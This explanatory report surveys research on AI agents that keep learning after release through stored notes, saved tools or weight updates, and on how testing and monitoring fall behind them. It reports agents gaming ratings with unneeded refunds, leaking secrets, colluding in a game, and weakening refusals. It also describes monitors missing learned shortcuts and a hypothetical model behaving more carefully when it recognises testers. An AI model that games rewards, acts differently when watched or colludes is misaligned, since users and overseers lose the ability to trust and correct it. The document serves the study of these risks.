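### Repeating whatever scored well

In those experiments, someone still had to ask for something harmful. Other lessons can cause harm even when a user makes an ordinary request. For example, a customer-service agent may notice that refunds tend to come with high ratings and begin offering them to customers who haven't asked for one.

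Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote the agent's past experiences and ratings by hand, then gave it a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each repeated what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. The average for seven models was 72%. Without the histories, no model did so in any case.

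The experiment shows that strong models of 2025 would copy a bad pattern once it was in their memory. Because the histories were handwritten, it can't measure how often an agent would develop such a pattern by itself. Telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the average to 51%, which is still high.

In a separate run, Shao and colleagues let the history develop as a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. They gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

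The episode meets all three conditions for exploration, but the trial itself did little harm. Suppose a refund costs the company $40. If the agent learns from the first one to give unnecessary refunds to a fifth of its next 10,000 customers, those refunds will cost $80,000. This was only one run with ten test requests, so it is weak evidence of how often such a collapse would happen.

The quality of the feedback makes a large difference. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading notes in the memories of nine models, then tested each model in three successive rounds and stored its responses. With no feedback, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 76% in the first round to 80% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, it rose from 72% to 88%. The planted notes made all these rates high, so the important result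 is the larger increase with biased feedback.

An agent can also learn a bad habit from accurate feedback. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents maths problems that they could solve by writing code, which deducted 0.7 points from their score, or by reasoning directly, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because writing code deducts 0.5 points more, it improves the expected score on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2). On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5).

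The agents worked on easy problems first, and a record of their choices and rewards stayed in the prompt when they moved on to hard ones. Han and colleagues had trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, to use code when appropriate. With no history, it used code on 57% of hard problems and got 59% of them right. After five rounds, it used code on 17% and got 45% right, worse than the 50% for the version without the extra training. GPT-4.1-mini's code use fell less, from 59% to 47%.

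Han and colleagues call this self-interested exploration, meaning that repeated rewards lead an agent away from the behaviour its developers trained into it. The results could also be explained more simply if the agent correctly learned that easy problems don't need code, then applied that lesson to problems that do. As with the skipped backup, skipping the code did no harm at first, and the damage came later when the agent made the same choice in a harder case.

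### Tools and skills that agents write themselves

Some agents store working programs as well as advice. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, each designed around a different security flaw. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could write and save a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path, which could make a tool that didn't check paths write outside the intended folder. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 56% to 76%.

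In about half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool had the flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The results don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake. Reuse clearly matters in another of the paper's examples, though, where an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

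A skill saved from a harmful request can also cause harm later, so clearing the conversation is not enough if the agent keeps its skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent recreates the leak. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 then did harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. An attacker supplied nearly half the tasks in each sequence, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary use.

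### Newer models and ordinary use

Two studies from 2026 come closer to ordinary use and include newer models. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 with no attacker involved. The agents first learned from ordinary tasks that encouraged them to be faster or more thorough. They then took the same safety tests as copies that had learned nothing.

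Learning raised the share of test tasks that the agents completed from 36% to 47%. But the agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. This contrast overstates the difference, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the learning agent failed. Across all 3,435 versions that the search tried, the learning agents failed 32% and the copies 24%. Only the learning agent failed in 514 versions, and only the copy failed in 242.

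Even the 32% comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a real assistant would go wrong. It is good evidence that learning made these agents less safe overall, although learning also coincided with safer behaviour in a fair number of cases. Storing tools and skills led to more failures (56% of the selected tests) than storing memories (37%). One agent took a tool that concealed sensitive details by default and rewrote it to conceal them only when asked.

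Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why simply counting an agent's mistakes over time can mislead. They ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company, using emails from the months before the company collapsed. Violations increased as the emails became more numerous and sensitive, but they also increased for an assistant without memory. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved copies of the assistant's memory at different sizes and gave it the same test requests with each copy.

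One set of tests used coding assistants that keep notes in plain files. Each of the 20 test requests involved a routine job in which the agent might expose a password or key, partly because of a note it had written. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated history. Violations rose with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and software. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 exposed secrets in two of the 20 requests (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on another. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

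Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the unrelated history drew the model's attention away from safety instructions and made handling secrets look routine. That history contained no risky trials and no rewards for bad behaviour, so stored experience could make even an agent that never experimented less safe. Stronger models generally did better in these studies, but all of them were affected.

### Habits that spread between agents

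Several agents can read and write the same store, so one agent's lesson can reach the others. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% when it read its own. Sonnet's success rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read notes from Mistral, the weaker model. The experiment shows that lessons in plain text can pass between quite different models, but the notes came from verified corrections, so it doesn't show that bad habits spread as easily.

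Sharing a store also makes a rare discovery more likely to reach every agent. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a bad shortcut on a given day. If they keep separate notes, about one of them will have the shortcut by evening. If they share a store, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent has found it and all 100 can read about it the next morning. This differs from training one shared model with a 1% chance of going wrong, because each agent is a separate opportunity for the bad lesson to enter the store. Not every agent that reads the note will follow it, but many more are exposed to it.

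Han and colleagues tested imitation with eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a simple investment game. In each round, every agent decided whether to collude. If enough agents joined, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it fell by 20%. The capital of those who stayed out didn't change. Joining therefore increases an agent's expected capital when the chance of success is above 50%. After each round, all eight agents saw what the others had done and earned.

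The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude. When collusion needed only four agents, the most effective training reduced the collusion rate from 77% to 36%, but the rate climbed again as the agents saw collusion succeed. In one game, five of the trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed, the other agents saw the losses, and the rate often dropped almost to zero by the third round.

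A shared history can thus spread caution as well as misconduct, depending on what happens first. The models were small and played three rounds of a game in which successful collusion was always rewarded. In a second game, agents bargained over a value that partly rival groups wanted to push up or down. Most models increasingly abandoned their assigned side over six rounds, but those trained to keep to it rarely did, so imitation doesn't always overcome training.

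### Reading and deleting the notes

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both consider stored text easier to repair than weights. An operator can restore the agent that the developer tested by emptying the store and removing any tools and instructions the agent has added, because the weights haven't changed. With dated copies of the store, an operator could have restored the round 50 notes of Shao and colleagues' service agent and preserved most of what it had learned.

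Finding the note to delete is the harder part. If 1,000 agents each complete 50 tasks a day and write one note per task, they produce 50,000 notes a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, or a full working day for 52 people.

Someone who carefully reads an agent's stored notes might still find nothing wrong. The notes that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe were ordinary instructions for harmless tasks. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two employees receive severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory system summarises these as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000. Both original records were accurate, but combining them produced the error. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by submitting harmless tasks whose stored lessons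 are unsafe only in combination. A store of 10,000 notes contains about 50 million pairs, so nobody can check every combination by hand.

Models can help check the notes. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading notes, along with web search for the question-and-answer tests. In the first round of those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe responses fell from 67% to 19%. But most models became worse at spotting misleading notes in later rounds. When users rewarded shortcuts, GPT-5's rate of unsafe responses rose from 16% to 46% over three rounds with the tool, compared with 78% by the end without it.

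Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* merges similar notes and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so a mistaken lesson can survive in a note that nobody has linked to the original. The lesson may also have become part of a tool or reached another team's memory store. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad note, or on whether the problem returns when the agent resumes learning.

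If the note about refunds is deleted, the model might well write it again. Customers will still give high ratings for refunds, and the model will be just as likely to try another unreasonable one and draw the same conclusion from the result.

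## Changing a model's weights while it is in use

Some systems learn while in use by changing the model's weights instead of keeping notes. The same weights produce the rest of the model's behaviour, including its refusals. The danger depends on how long the change lasts, where the training data come from, and whether the model has to try things on real systems to collect those data.

### Adapting to one request

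Test-time training usually leaves no lasting change. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A request arrives, and the model starts from its released weights.
2. The system trains the model for a handful of updates, on the request itself or on a few related examples.
3. The model answers with the adapted weights.
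4. The system discards the changes before the next request.

When the system trains on the request alone, each update has the form

θ′ = θ − η × ∇L(x; θ), where L(x; θ) = −log p_θ(x)

Here x is the text of the request, p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that text, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The loss L is high when this probability is low, so each step that lowers the loss makes the text more probable. Suppose a request includes a server's manual that names the web service "frontdesk". At first the model gives that name a 1% probability where it belongs, which is a loss of 4.6. If a few updates raise the probability to 40%, the loss falls to 0.9, and the model is more likely to use the right name in its commands.

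The model learns from data in the user's request and doesn't try out actions in order to learn. The reset means that every request starts with the same weights, so mistakes can't build up from one request to the next. But the reset restores only the model, so if the agent deletes a folder while using the adapted weights, the folder stays deleted.

Some versions let the model attempt the task and train on the scores of its attempts. Attempts made on a customer's server could do as much damage as any other trial, even though the weights would return to normal afterwards.

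Brief changes can also affect safety. Antonelli and colleagues found that adapting to the request alone weakened refusals in smaller models but barely affected the larger ones, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters.

### Training on a stream of one-off tasks

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a prototype that retains the changes to its weights and keeps adding to them. The system looks like an ordinary chat model to its users.

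CLaaS uses methods that can learn from a single attempt, because a model working on a customer's server can't repeat a real task. This constraint rules out group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task.

Two processes run at the same time. The first runs the current model on each task as it arrives, scores the result with a checking program, and saves the attempt and its score in a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once the buffer holds enough examples, the second process trains on a random batch of them. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. It then loads the new adapter into the running model, so the next user gets the updated version.

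The buffer lets the system learn more from each attempt. Suppose it holds 200 attempts, each update draws 20 of them, and an attempt stays for 25 updates. The system then trains on each attempt 2.5 times on average. This reuse matters when every attempt involves a real customer, but it also gives a misleading success 2.5 times the influence it would have if the system trained on it once.

As with Cursor's Tab, data from an older policy become less reliable as the model changes. CLaaS reweights them with a ratio:

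ρ = probability of the response under the current weights / its probability under the weights that produced it

If a good response had a 10% chance when the model gave it and now has a 13% chance, ρ is 1.3. With a cap of 1.2, the system gains nothing from that old attempt by raising the probability further. With this correction, results for one of the training methods improved as Fallah and colleagues kept attempts for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they kept them for 50.

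They tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios in which the model had to follow several complex rules. Another model played users who tried to talk it into breaking the rules and adapted as it improved. The share of scenarios in which the model kept to the rules rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with the best training method. When they instead put examples from earlier scenarios in the prompt, the share was 24.1%. Updating the weights with a reward for keeping to the rules therefore made this model much better at one kind of safe behaviour.

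This was a small test with simulated users. In real use, the trials would happen on customers' systems, and the customers' requests would determine the training data. The published algorithm also has no safety test between updating the model and using it, whereas Cursor runs regression tests before it releases a new version of Composer.

### A model that edits itself

A model can also take over part of the training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model writes its own training examples and can choose some of the training settings. An ordinary training program then updates the weights. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, the model writes several versions of the examples, and the system trains it on each version to see which helps most.

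In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues removed the training program. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and let it change them by writing code. They call this self-rewriting.

A session starts with a report on how the model did on 256 practice maths problems. In one session, 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before they finished, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model can then read its weights and internal activity, write new values, and run itself up to 20 times. It uses most of these runs to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. In the stricter of two set-ups, the surrounding software tests the edit at the end on 256 practice problems that the model can't read during the session. The model sees the result and then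 submits or withdraws the edit.

In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. On 490 problems it had never seen, the original model answered 57.2% correctly, and the edited versions answered 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% correctly. The best edit gained 6.6 percentage points by raising one setting by 0.5 in 48 of the model's layers. The share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

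These gains did not build on one another, because each session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the last. No edited model has yet edited itself further.

The trials meet all three conditions for exploration, since the model tries different edits, can't predict what they will do, and changes its next edit in response. But a bad edit breaks only a version of the model that nobody is using. The smaller models in the study made many bad edits. One with 9 billion parameters tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could never show a drop in accuracy. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

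Even the check on reserved problems was a rough guide. Two of the three submitted edits gained the same 2.5 points on it, but one then gained 6.6 points on the unseen problems and the other only 0.5, which could be chance. The check also measured only maths, so an edit that made the model finish more answers and refuse fewer harmful requests would have passed. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every model produced this way for safety and confirming it before use.

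| Mechanism | What persists | Who chooses the data | Do the trials touch the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training with a reset | Nothing in the weights | The user, through the request | No, if it trains only on text |
| CLaaS | An adapter that keeps changing | Users and their systems | Yes in real use, though the test simulated them |
| Self-rewriting | An accepted edit, until another replaces it | Researchers supply practice problems, and the model picks among them | No, it tests edits on itself |

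### Why refusals can weaken

Training the server agent on successful repairs changes weights that the agent also uses to refuse a request to wipe a competitor's server. If the reward counts only finished repairs, it does not drop when the refusal gets weaker.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured the effect over three rounds of ordinary training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 medical examples, then 5,000 legal ones and finally 5,000 programming ones. Its score in these subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7. Its safety score, an average of its results on refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have noticed little change.

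One explanation is that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained state, in which it had learned to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests. This pull weakens refusals even if the new examples are harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this explanation.

The overlap between useful learning and safety seems to be only partial. Guo and colleagues used examples of safe behaviour to find the directions in the weights that matter most for it, then removed most of each update that lay along them. In its strictest form the rule is

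new update = g − Πg

where g is the update that the task calls for and Πg is the part of it that affects safe behaviour. If an update moves the weights by 3 in a direction that matters only for legal work and by 4 in one that matters for refusals, the system keeps the 3 and drops the 4. With this rule, a penalty for changing answers to safety prompts and occasional retraining on them, the model ended with a safety score of 85.2 and a subject score of 61.4.

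That is a large improvement for a small loss of skill. However, the method protects only behaviour that someone thought to include in the examples. A developer can easily collect harmful requests and proper refusals, but would find it much harder to list every precaution a careful engineer takes before a repair. The models were also small and old, and were trained on prepared datasets rather than their own experience.

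### Training on self-made tasks

Shao and colleagues studied models that produced their own training experience. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between writing programming tasks and solving them. It earns rewards for correct solutions and for tasks that are hard enough to learn from. A program checks the results by running code.

They first compared four published Absolute-Zero models with the model each was trained from. On 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The drop was far larger on requests for malicious code, which they tested in the two models built for programming. One model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the other's from 32.5% to 5.0%.

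Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models themselves to see how the decline developed. They measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual downward trend. A gradual departure from the behaviour that developers tested at release is called drift. Their memory agent, by contrast, changed suddenly after one well-rated refund. Drift is hard to see from one update to the next. If a fall of 7 points were spread evenly over 200 steps, every 10 steps would change the response to only one or two of the 400 requests.

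The researchers looked through one model's self-made tasks and solutions and found only harmless programming. When they trained the starting model to copy the correct solutions directly, its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. The training method can therefore greatly affect safety even when the material is harmless. All four models gave unsafe responses to about a third of the harmful requests before any self-training, so these results may not apply to models with strong safety training.

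The other main experiment used SEAgent, a computer-use agent that practises in real software on tasks that get harder as it improves. Practice made it much more capable, raising its success rate in one code editor from 13.0% to 40.5%. But it also completed the unsafe action more often in 140 risky test cases, with the rate rising from 39.5% to 55.3%. In cases involving phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Before training, the agent had avoided clicking on these sites. It had also refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but did so after training.

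Part of this increase could come from skill, because a more capable agent completes more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones. But clicking on a bad link takes little skill, and a separate measure of whether the agent intended the unsafe action also rose in most categories. Unsafe completions fell in one category, tests involving CAPTCHAs, from 44.4% to 12.5%. The figure for any single category is rough because the 140 cases are spread over ten categories.

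All of this self-training happened offline, before anyone used the resulting models, so it bears on deployment only by analogy. An agent that trained on completed customer tasks would also be rewarded for finishing and see few examples of when to stop. But customers might complain about unsafe actions, which could lower the reward. The experiments show that practice on harmless tasks can make a model less cautious, but not how quickly this would happen in a product.

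### When the reward leaves safety alone

Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had been trained on maths or programming problems with checkable answers. On five collections of harmful prompts, the models were as safe as before this training, or safer.

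Cho and colleagues also worked out when this should happen. Suppose a model can respond in several ways, and way r succeeds with probability g(r). If training rewards success and penalises departures from the original model, the best new policy is

new probability of r = old probability of r × exp(g(r) / β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore favours whatever succeeds. If success has no statistical connection with safety, the average level of safety doesn't change. This is plausible for maths, where the correct answers are hardly ever the dangerous ones.

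It is much less plausible for an agent at work. Suppose the server agent skips the backup in 1% of repairs. It finishes 80% of repairs on time when it makes a backup, and all of them when it doesn't. If β is 0.05 and the reward is for finishing on time, the formula raises the share of skipped backups from 1% to 36%. If the developer then treats the new version as the original and trains again, the share rises to 97%. A penalty for departing from the released model would have kept the share at 36%. A model trained with CLaaS can shift repeatedly in this way, because the cap on ρ compares the current model with the version that made each attempt, not with the released model.

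Absolute-Zero also used checkable rewards and Qwen2.5 models, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. In Cho and colleagues' study, the training problems came from people rather than the model, and training was stopped early. The two groups also used different safety tests, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Both groups found that training a model to copy solutions tends to do more damage than reinforcement learning.

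### Who chooses the training situations

Before release, a developer can inspect the training tasks, remove those that reward cheating and add examples of good refusals, but an agent that learns in use trains on whatever its customers ask for. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a new phase of training aimed at doing well at whatever job the agent has.

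The essay compares the effect to what jobs do to people. Workers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The work rewards these habits even though nobody sets out to teach them. In the essay's example from research, an agent learned from a simulated student who wanted help with homework but didn't want it to look as if an AI had written it. A developer choosing tasks with honesty in mind would probably have left that one out.

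A system that trains on everything it receives does not select its examples, and selection can affect its safety even when every example is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on different parts of an ordinary instruction dataset. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, small further changes to the weights made the model's safety collapse. After training on examples with moderate gradients, the model was about as robust as the original.

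The developer keeps some control. It still decides what to reward, which experiences to let into the buffer and how far the weights may move. It could also add a little training on good character every day, as the essay suggests. But it has to make these decisions before it knows what customers will ask for. Shao and colleagues found that repairing the damage afterwards only partly worked. A short round of safety training recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points that one Absolute-Zero model had lost.

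### Which harms return

Continually updating a model from live tasks brings back both harms. If an agent working through CLaaS tries an unfamiliar command on a customer's database, the customer bears the loss, and the agent can't try again on a fresh copy. If the command happens to work, the updated adapter can spread the habit to everyone who shares it. Cursor's online training of Composer has the same structure. Its results come from real users, but they measure edits, complaints and waiting time, so they don't show how the training affects refusals.

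Test-time training on a text does not bring back either harm in a lasting form. When the model learns from attempts at a task, the danger depends almost entirely on whether those attempts run in a sandbox or on a live system.

In self-rewriting as Fan and colleagues tested it, the main risk is harm from what the model learns, rather than from the edits it tries. The model can try a hundred bad edits without hurting anyone, but an edit that does well on practice problems may have removed a precaution that none of them tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that a robot could keep its weights fixed while it works, collect its failures, and rewrite itself between tasks. Trying edits would still be harmless, although the failures would have happened in the real world. If a company instead judged edits by giving them to customers and keeping the ones that did best, trying a bad edit could harm the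 customers who received it.

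## Safety testing and rules that assume a model stays the same

Developers and regulators test AI models for safety mainly before release. The results stay useful only if the deployed model still behaves like the tested one. That is reasonable to expect if the weights are frozen, but if a system learns during use, its behavior can move away from what the tests found without anyone deciding to change it.

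### The static-deployment assumption

Safety testing relies on a static-deployment assumption, which is that results obtained on the released version hold for every user and every later date. Let m(z) be the result of some test on a system in internal state z, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. Testers measure m(z₀), where z₀ is the state at release, and assume that

m(z_u(s, t)) ≈ m(z₀) for every user u, session s and turn t

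A fully frozen system stays at z₀, so the assumption that the model stays the same holds exactly. When a system learns separately for each user, every copy builds up its own history, so a test result may be accurate for only some users.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that testers already allow for some change. Besides the version due for release, testers also test versions with extra training and versions without the usual safety training. These tests give some idea of how a user could change the model by fine-tuning it, but much less of how six months of ordinary repairs would change it.

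A capability test might measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the model can't acquire the missing skill later. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, also find the weaknesses of only one version. Developers publish both kinds of result in a system card. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* compares this card to a nutrition label, which is accurate because nobody changes the food after the label is printed.

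Monitors, which are programs that watch a system in use, can also become outdated as the system learns, because developers tune them on the released version. Suppose a monitor reads the server agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm when the agent decides to skip a backup. If the agent's notes now call this shortcut "the standard procedure", the monitor may miss it. It may also raise false alarms about things the agent has since learned to do properly. The monitor is meant to catch what the release tests miss, but it can fail at the same time as those tests and for the same reason.

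### A coding assistant after six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate how test results become outdated. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and follows standard guidelines for secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

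Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting security holes, so the results of its original capability test are no longer accurate. Other users argue when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. CodeBot learns that giving in after an argument usually leaves the user satisfied.

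An attacker who gets working malware is satisfied too, so users' reactions can't teach CodeBot to tell the two groups apart. Suppose it refused 98% of requests for malware at release, and the rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point a day. After 180 days it refuses 80%, so these requests succeed ten times as often, although the change from one day to the next is too small to notice. CodeBot might also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more carefully. Repeating the old tests would then give a falsely reassuring result.

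Frequent retesting takes a lot of computing power. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. If one round of safety tests took an hour on one machine, testing them all would require 30,000 machines running around the clock.

Testers can't save much work by repeating only the tests that seem relevant to what a model has learned, because learning one thing can change behavior that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, which nobody would have thought to test for.

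The model can also learn from repeated tests. A developer can prevent it from learning directly by testing a copy and discarding that copy afterwards. But a developer who keeps whichever updates score well will still gradually select for models that are good at the tests.

Checks that need fewer resources, such as metamorphic testing, might help. In metamorphic testing, testers check that an irrelevant change to the input leaves the answer the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, and testers can check this even after the laws change. The server agent should ask for confirmation before deleting a database whether the customer is polite or rude. However, an agent that has stopped asking anyone for confirmation would also pass this test.

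The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model for the features that produce refusals. If researchers had identified 50 of them, a program could check them after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding these features describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track them as the model learns.

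### Losing the last move

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the problem as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Safety measures are now among the last changes a developer makes before people use a model, and ordinary use can't undo them because it doesn't change the weights. When a system keeps learning, its users' tasks become the latest influence on its behaviour.

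This affects even the earliest precautions. Developers can filter dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, out of pretraining text. A frozen model can still find and read such material online during a session, but it can absorb only a limited amount. A model that learns in use could study the material over many sessions and retain it.

Filtering what a model learns after release would help, but it is harder than filtering data for today's fine-tuning services. Those services receive a customer's whole dataset at once, so a filter can examine all the examples together. An attacker could give a learning agent the same examples one at a time over several weeks, each harmless by itself. If the agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can at least check what the agent kept.

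The essay also points out that continual learning could speed up safety training, because a developer who sees an agent misbehave could quickly teach it to handle that situation better. Safety training would then be repeated instead of happening once at the end. This would work only for problems that someone notices, and the essay leaves open whether methods that teach skills well will teach safe behaviour equally well.

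### Testing where a system can go

Since testing every version is impractical, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories, the paths that systems' behaviour follows as they learn. They describe behaviour at each point with a profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do. Evaluators would map the profiles a system could reach, estimate how likely each one is, and forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

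The mapping takes place in a sandbox:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the released system.
2. Each copy goes through a long series of sessions. The tasks can come from the evaluators or from simulated users who react to the system, or the system can choose them itself.
3. The copies receive feedback and learn from it just as they would in use.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and safety.
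5. They use the recorded paths to train a monitor that predicts later behaviour from a system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

Suppose evaluators run 200 copies of the server agent for 1,000 sessions each and test every copy every 50 sessions. That takes 4,000 tests, which is a lot of work but a fixed amount. Even if no copy learns to skip backups, the chance of a copy learning to do so could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 200 would. If 10,000 customers each ran a copy for as long, about 150 of the copies would then learn the habit.

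The monitor could help with those. If one customer's agent has collected dozens of notes praising speed and has a week of urgent repairs ahead, the monitor might warn that the agent is likely to start skipping backups. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention an early example for learning within a single session, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its prompt.

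They also concede two obstacles from the study of dynamical systems. The first is chaos, where tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two nearly identical agents doubled every ten sessions, a difference of 0.001 would grow to about 1 after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions. This is why long-range weather forecasts fail even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

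The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it falls into and tends not to leave. For example, an agent that stores notes in favour of refunds will retrieve them, give more refunds and write more such notes. All 200 copies in the sandbox might settle into good habits, while a rare series of customers could push a released copy into bad ones. No finite number of good test runs can rule out a bad attractor, though a single run can be enough to prove that one exists. An attacker could also search for inputs that push a copy into a bad attractor.

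How a system explores affects both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect curiosity to make a system more sensitive to small differences, and therefore harder to forecast, but also to take it into regions that evaluators would otherwise miss. A system that avoids surprises should be steadier but may get stuck in a bad pattern.

So far these are analogies. Nobody has measured how chaotic real learning agents are, and it may vary a great deal between designs. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to measure this by testing current agents with memory, and want developers to prefer learning methods that prove predictable. They accept that predictable learning might be impossible for general-purpose systems, but argue that only these experiments could show that.

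They also consider whether existing methods would be enough. Output filters would still catch plainly harmful text, but they could miss newly learned behaviour or detect it too late. Developers already use fine-tuning and red-teaming to explore what a model might become. This is similar in spirit, but it ignores the experiences a particular copy is likely to have. Running every test after every step works for online learning on a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant.

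Another objection is that developers already can't test every agent, because customers build new ones around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and think trajectory testing is part of the solution to that problem too.

### Months of history are hard to fake

A sandbox is useful only if its histories resemble real ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses Alex Mallen's argument that evaluators could probably create a memory store as large as a real agent's, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect inside it.

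For example, the server agent might edit a configuration file in January. A colleague then writes a script that relies on the edit, the script fails in March, and the agent concludes that the colleague's scripts are unreliable. In May it overrides one of those scripts without asking. A developer could generate 10,000 plausible notes about servers, but they would lack this kind of history, in which each event follows from something the agent did earlier and how someone responded.

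Simulated users can respond to the agent, so a long simulation would produce some chains of this kind. But the simulation would have to cover months of work before every release, and Cursor's experience suggests that programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. The agent might also notice the test and behave differently.

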